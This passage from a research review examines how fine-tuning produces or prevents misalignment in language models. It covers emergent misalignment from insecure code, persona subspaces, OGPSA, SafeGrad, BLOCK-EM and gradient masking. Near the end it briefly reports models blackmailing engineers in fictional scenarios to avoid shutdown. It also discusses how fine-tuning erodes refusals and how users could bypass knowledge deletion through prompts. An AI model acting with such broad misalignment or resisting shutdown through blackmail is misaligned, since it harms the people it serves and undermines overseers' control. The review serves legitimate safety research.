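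However, harmful behaviour doesn't depend only on the deleted weights, and those weights also affect other behaviour. The edited models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so much of the underlying knowledge had survived. A model that keeps only the identified weights can't produce anything useful. Orgad and colleagues could also impair either refusal or the production of harmful content while leaving the other intact, so "safety" may be too broad a category to have its own weights.

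### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow lesson

Emergent misalignment is the reverse case, in which a small change to the weights makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Low-rank updates can be enough to cause misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After low-rank LoRA training, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They also measured a "persona direction", the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Even a rank-one adapter moved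 the activations towards this direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away.

One explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work that found broad misalignment to have a lower loss than the narrow solution. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its answers to medical questions depend on 3a + b, and its answers to all other questions depend on 3a. Training on bad medical advice pushes 3a + b to 1. Under gradient descent, weight a moves three times as far as weight b, and they end at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the other answers change by 0.9. Moving only b would have changed only the medical answers, but the weights would have had to move about three times as far.

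Drake and Eberstadt argue that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn insecure code without this shortcut. But low rank isn't the only factor, because when they fully fine-tuned a Qwen model on openly bad medical advice, it also became broadly misaligned, in about 24% of answers.

The effect can also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained the quick recovery. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that 1.8% to 5.2% of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material. The original finding was that presenting the code as teaching material largely prevents misalignment.

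### A cause need not be an exclusive carrier

In the medical example, moving a is enough to produce bad medical advice, but it also changes every other answer, and moving b while a stays frozen could produce the same advice. Shielding a direction avoids side effects only if nothing else depends on that direction, and it works reliably only if no other direction can produce the same behaviour. Showing that a direction causes a behaviour does not establish either condition.

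Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that adding a direction to a model's activations can switch refusals on or off, but point out that this doesn't make the direction a stable subspace reserved for safety.

Nadaf found a small persona subspace by having a model read the same answers under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then comparing the activations. Adding this subspace to the activations of a model that had never trained on bad advice made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Removing it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%.

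By these tests, the persona subspace is clearly a cause of the misalignment. But removing it also reduced the model's score from 0.90 to zero on the narrow behaviour it was meant to learn. Part of that drop comes from the measurement, because the narrow and broad scores use the same alignment ratings. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so by then much of the behaviour may no longer have depended on it.

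The result also doesn't carry over directly from activations to weights. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight gradients, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal. The part of a finished update in the subspace was only 0.3% of the update's size, and subtracting it had no more effect than subtracting a random part.

Shared components are easier to find than exclusive ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared three Qwen2.5-3B adapters trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Three attention heads ranked among the five most important in all three models. Restoring the original contributions of each model's top five heads cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, while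 the answers stayed coherent. The remaining misalignment must come from elsewhere in the models.

Orgad and colleagues came closer to separating the broad behaviour from the narrow one. They deleted a small set of weights before fine-tuning models on bad advice. The models still learned the advice but became less misaligned on other subjects than models fine-tuned with all their weights. In most cases, deleting weights found with one subject also helped with another.

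Nadaf found weight directions with a similar role in the updates of models that had already become misaligned. Preventing a new fine-tune from using these directions lowered its preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The evidence for this effect was borderline. The restricted model also lost more than half of its measured ability to portray a bad character when asked, which a novelist or a safety tester might need.

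## Safety methods that control which directions or weights change

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at other things, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) treats this decline as catastrophic forgetting and uses gradient projection to try to prevent it. Other methods use similar tools to keep a model safe during later fine-tuning, or to confine a dangerous ability to weights that a developer can delete.

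### Adding safety without losing ability

Sun and colleagues' method is called Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). It needs two small reference sets, one of 200 helpful answers and one of 200 truthful answers, and works as follows:

1. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each reference set.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, dropping any that nearly duplicates another.
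3. Compute the gradient of the safety loss and subtract the part that lies in the span of those vectors.
4. Update the weights with what remains.

The protected subspace therefore has only two dimensions, in a model with more than seven billion weights. The method doesn't need this subspace to contain all of the model's general abilities, which it can't, because a small step perpendicular to a loss's gradient leaves that loss unchanged to first order, wherever the network stores the ability. Of all the directions that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected gradient lowers the safety loss fastest.

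OGPSA can work even if, as Ponkshe and colleagues' tests suggest, no weight directions are reserved for safety, because it only needs a local estimate of what to protect. Suppose a model has two weights that each affect both safety and general ability. The general-ability gradient is (1, 1) and the safety gradient is (3, 1). Subtracting the part of the safety gradient that is parallel to the general-ability gradient, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1). A step against (1, −1) still improves safety, at a fifth of the original rate, and to first order doesn't affect general ability. The method fails if the two gradients are parallel, because nothing remains after the subtraction.

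Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 safety examples. They trained with SFT alone, with direct preference optimization (DPO) alone, and with SFT followed by DPO. DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows Qwen's percentage scores after SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject measures how safely a model answers when an attacker disguises harmful requests, and the WildChat column gives the share of toxic requests it refuses. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

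| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary, then averaged with the original weights | 73.4 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 60.4 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 69.9 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 |
| 10,000 general examples added | 73.2 | 35.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

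OGPSA kept nearly all of the safety gain and restored the IFEval score. This experiment also comes closer to a fair control than most in the earlier section on protecting directions. Two random directions would hold less than a billionth of the safety gradient's energy on average, so projecting them out would amount to ordinary training, and the choice of directions must therefore matter. A smaller update alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because averaging with the original weights shrinks the update without changing its direction, and the averaged model was less safe and worse at following instructions than the OGPSA model.

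Results on other measures were more mixed. MMLU was lower with OGPSA than with ordinary training. SimpleQA is a weak test of lost knowledge because the original model answered only 3.3% of the questions correctly, and a model that has learned to decline more often would also score lower. On Llama, OGPSA raised IFEval from 43.3% to 57.7%, well below the original model's 67.3%, but refusals of toxic WildChat requests fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

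The protection is also narrower than the name "general-capability subspace" implies. In DPO runs on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.6% without projection, 1.9% when the method protected only the helpfulness gradient, and 3.2% when it protected only the truthfulness gradient. Small differences in IFEval scores mean little, because the score varied between 61.2% and 64.3% with no clear trend as the reference sets grew from 50 to 200 examples.

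The most informative ablation varies how often the method recomputes the protected directions. The SimpleQA score was 3.4% with an update every five DPO steps, 2.9% with an update every ten, and 1.5% with directions computed only once at the start, which was no better than without projection. This suggests that truthfulness does not depend on one fixed direction, because the first estimate should then have kept working.

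The valley example shows one reason why the estimate has to change. The old task's gradient is zero at its minimum, x = y = 0, so there is nothing to project out, and the first step towards the new task moves x and y equally. After that step, the old task's gradient points almost entirely along x, so projecting it out leaves the next step almost entirely along y. Recomputing the gradient as the weights move gives the method some information about curvature that a single gradient lacks.

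### Keeping safety through later fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face the opposite problem, because the new training can undo the safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes two gradients at every step, one for the customer's task and one for safety. If their inner product is negative, following the task gradient would harm safety, so SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. For example, if the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−3, 4), the task gradient becomes (0, 4). SafeGrad leaves a task gradient of (3, 4) unchanged, whereas OGPSA would remove the 3 even though it helps safety. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient to the update.

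SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the current model's, measured on 100 harmful requests with safe answers. The loss and its gradient are both zero when fine-tuning begins. Once the weights have moved by Δ, the gradient is approximately FΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for those requests. The gradient is therefore largest when the weights have moved in the directions that most affect the model's answers. Like OGPSA, SafeGrad identifies what to protect during training.

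Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples that mixed film-review classification with harmful answers. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that got unsafe answers.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% |
| SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| Lisa, which alternates task and safety training | 13.1% | 44.5% |
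| PTST, which adds a safety prompt only after training | 3.7% | 19.7% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 94% with every method. SafeGrad also did well on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and when the task was grade-school mathematics. But the safety examples, the harmful training data and the test requests all came from versions of the same dataset, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of harm. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

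It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the projection, because the ablations don't include the same KL loss without it. The cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25% and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. The projection removes a share of the task gradient's squared norm equal to the square of the cosine, which is only about 0.3% at −0.05 and 2.6% at −0.16. The safety gradient also pulls the model back at every step, and the choice of safety loss matters. Replacing the KL loss with ordinary SFT on the safety answers raised the unsafe share from 4.4% to 11.7% when 20% of the data was harmful. Yi and colleagues also use AdamW, and Chavan and colleagues found that Adam can turn a projected gradient back towards the direction it was meant to avoid.

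### Is losing safety just forgetting?

SafeGrad explains the loss of safety in almost the same way that catastrophic forgetting is usually explained, with safety as the old task. Refusal is a learned behaviour stored in the same weights as everything else, and the gradient of a new task does not distinguish it from other behaviour. If models lose safety through ordinary forgetting, methods developed for one problem should work for the other. Both fields already use projection and replay of old examples.

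The small positive cosine on harmless data is a problem for this view. It suggests no conflict, yet fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset made Llama-2-chat-7B much less safe in the SaLoRA experiments. Forgetting could still explain the damage if the new updates overlap with safety's few sharp directions, as Peng and colleagues found for image classifiers. The cosine could easily hide such an overlap because it averages over billions of weights. One could test this by measuring how much of a harmless update lies along the sharpest directions of the safety loss and comparing that with a random update of the same size.

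An informal toy experiment illustrates how refusal behaviour can erode. A small transformer learned an ordinary task and a refusal rule, and was then trained on an unrelated task in three runs with different random seeds. A monitor tracked its activations and gradients. The prediction, fixed in advance, was that the monitor would raise an alarm before the model failed at either the ordinary task or the refusal rule.

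The prediction was wrong for the ordinary task, whose accuracy fell below 90% by step 20, before the alarm at step 60. The refusal lasted until steps 210, 300 and 2,000 in the three runs, so the alarm came before it failed. The model's internal preference for refusing over complying shrank smoothly in every run, even though the visible behaviour failed at very different steps. In a control where the new task used a different vocabulary, the alarm also went off and the ordinary task deteriorated just as quickly, but the refusal survived in two of the three runs.

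A refusal can weaken for a long time before the model's answers change. But the experiment doesn't show that the two behaviours failed through the same directions, and its refusal rule may have been unusually hard to disrupt. The refusal gradient's size was about 0.0002, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary task. In real chat models, safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, which could make refusals easier to lose.

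### Blocking features instead of weights

Emergent misalignment differs from forgetting in that training adds a behaviour instead of removing one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to prevent emergent misalignment by restricting a model's activations while leaving its weights free to change. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

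To choose the features, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They looked for features in layer 20 whose strength had changed, tested which ones could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when removed from the misaligned one, and kept 20. During new fine-tuning, a penalty applies whenever one of these features moves beyond its original strength in the harmful direction. For example, if a harmful feature rises from its original strength of 2 to 2.5, the penalty is proportional to 0.25, but if it falls to 1.5 there is no penalty.

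Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction with little incoherence. Penalizing the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment in six other fields, including health and law. At one setting, the reduction averaged 93%, while the models still gave the bad advice they had been trained to give about as often as before. Penalizing 20 random features had no such effect.

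The protection wore off with longer training. After two passes through the financial data with a fairly strong penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the route that the new misalignment took:

- Freezing the later layers didn't prevent it, so it didn't depend on changes after the blocked layer.
- Replacing layer 20's activations with the original model's, as the model wrote each token, eliminated it.
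- A new search found other features in layer 20 that could also control misalignment, and blocking these as well kept it lower.

The most likely explanation is that training found other directions in the same layer. The 20 features were one cause of misalignment, but not the only possible one. The penalty worked for one pass because those features were the easiest way to lower the loss, and the training data kept reinforcing any other way to lower it. Any method that protects a fixed list of directions could fail like this, so testing it for only one pass can make it look safer than it is.

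### Choosing where a dangerous ability goes

Removing an ability from a trained model requires finding where it is stored. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient Routing* that this is hard, and that models often relearn a deleted concept quickly, perhaps because the deletion missed part of it. They instead choose before training which weights will hold the knowledge, so developers don't have to find a subspace afterwards. They add spare neurons to a network, let selected text update only those neurons, and delete them after training.

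Training only certain weights on labelled dangerous text, then deleting those weights, has an advantage over leaving that text out of the training data. It can also remove what the model would otherwise learn from dangerous text that nobody has labelled. Suppose a model's output on dangerous text is a + b and should be 1, and both weights start at zero. Ordinary training moves both to 0.5, so deleting a leaves half the ability. If labelled examples can update only a, it rises to 1. The error on unlabelled examples is then already zero, so b stays at zero, and deleting a removes the whole ability. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

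In their largest test, a language model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary text about as much as on hazardous biology text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two hazardous examples, the model's loss was above its pre-deletion level by 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on hazardous biology. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the neurons had absorbed related knowledge too.

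Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called it selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every block. The three kinds of text had different effects:

| Text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Train | Stay fixed |
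| Labelled as other topics | Switched off | Train |
| Unlabelled | Train | Train |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights for some of the text so that the network learns to function without them. After training, the developer permanently sets these weights to zero.

The final model had 254 million weights. At any given loss on general topics, it predicted biology text worse than models trained on filtered data did, which was the goal. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. To test whether the knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on a mixture that included biology. It took 350 steps to match a model trained on everything. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science also took 350 steps, while one that had "unlearned" biology after ordinary training took only 50.

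The experiments measured absorption in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The trend is encouraging, but the models are tiny, and Spanish stories are much easier to distinguish from English ones than dangerous biology is from medicine.

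Gradient masking also has to start early, because it stops new text from changing the original weights but doesn't remove what they already contain. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge in an already trained model into removable "experts", subnetworks that process only some tokens. It reports that with gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% after the removable experts were deleted on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where guessing would score 25%. The method needs extra steps to make the original experts forget, send hazardous text to the new ones and clean up what remains.

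### When the danger depends on general skills

Choosing the weights in advance doesn't separate abilities that depend on one another. Planning a biological attack would take specialist facts, but also chemistry, laboratory technique and the ability to follow a long argument. Ordinary text also teaches those general skills. In selective gradient masking, the model predicts ordinary text with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights must learn whatever that text requires, and deleting the reserved weights can remove only what ordinary text didn't teach.

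A developer could label more text as dangerous, for example all of microbiology, but the model would lose more useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily damage others entangled with it, and argue only that routing could improve the trade-off. The Wikipedia experiment provides some evidence for this. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the masked model's loss was between those of models trained with narrow and broad filters, while it had less knowledge of biology than either.

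Because the model keeps its general skills, a user could get around the deletion by putting the missing facts in the prompt and letting the model reason from them. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is. Deletion still makes misuse harder when the missing facts are hard to obtain, but it will do little if the danger lies mostly in the model's ability to plan and reason.

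A developer could keep a second version of the model, with the reserved weights intact, for legitimate users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a June 2026 study listed by Anthropic, explores this idea using modules of dual-use knowledge that a developer can switch on or off.

### How far alignment training carries over

None of these methods determines how widely a model applies a safety lesson. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this behaviour to study which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in the fictional scenarios to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different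 from being in the dilemma. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found both good and poor generalization, depending on the training data. But their successes came from particular interventions and tests, so Lindsey's account is probably the better guide to what a developer should expect by default.

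This behavioural evidence can't show which weights changed. A broad change in behaviour could come from directions that many abilities share rather than from a dedicated safety subspace. That could be a problem for projection methods. In the earlier example of bad medical advice, changing the shared weight a affected every answer, while changing b affected only the medical ones. The same would be true of good advice. If a method protects a because general abilities depend on it, safety training can change only b, and the model may learn to behave well only in situations like its training examples. Sun and colleagues' safety tests include disguised requests, but a stronger check would compare OGPSA with ordinary safety training on unfamiliar dilemmas like those Kutasov and colleagues used.
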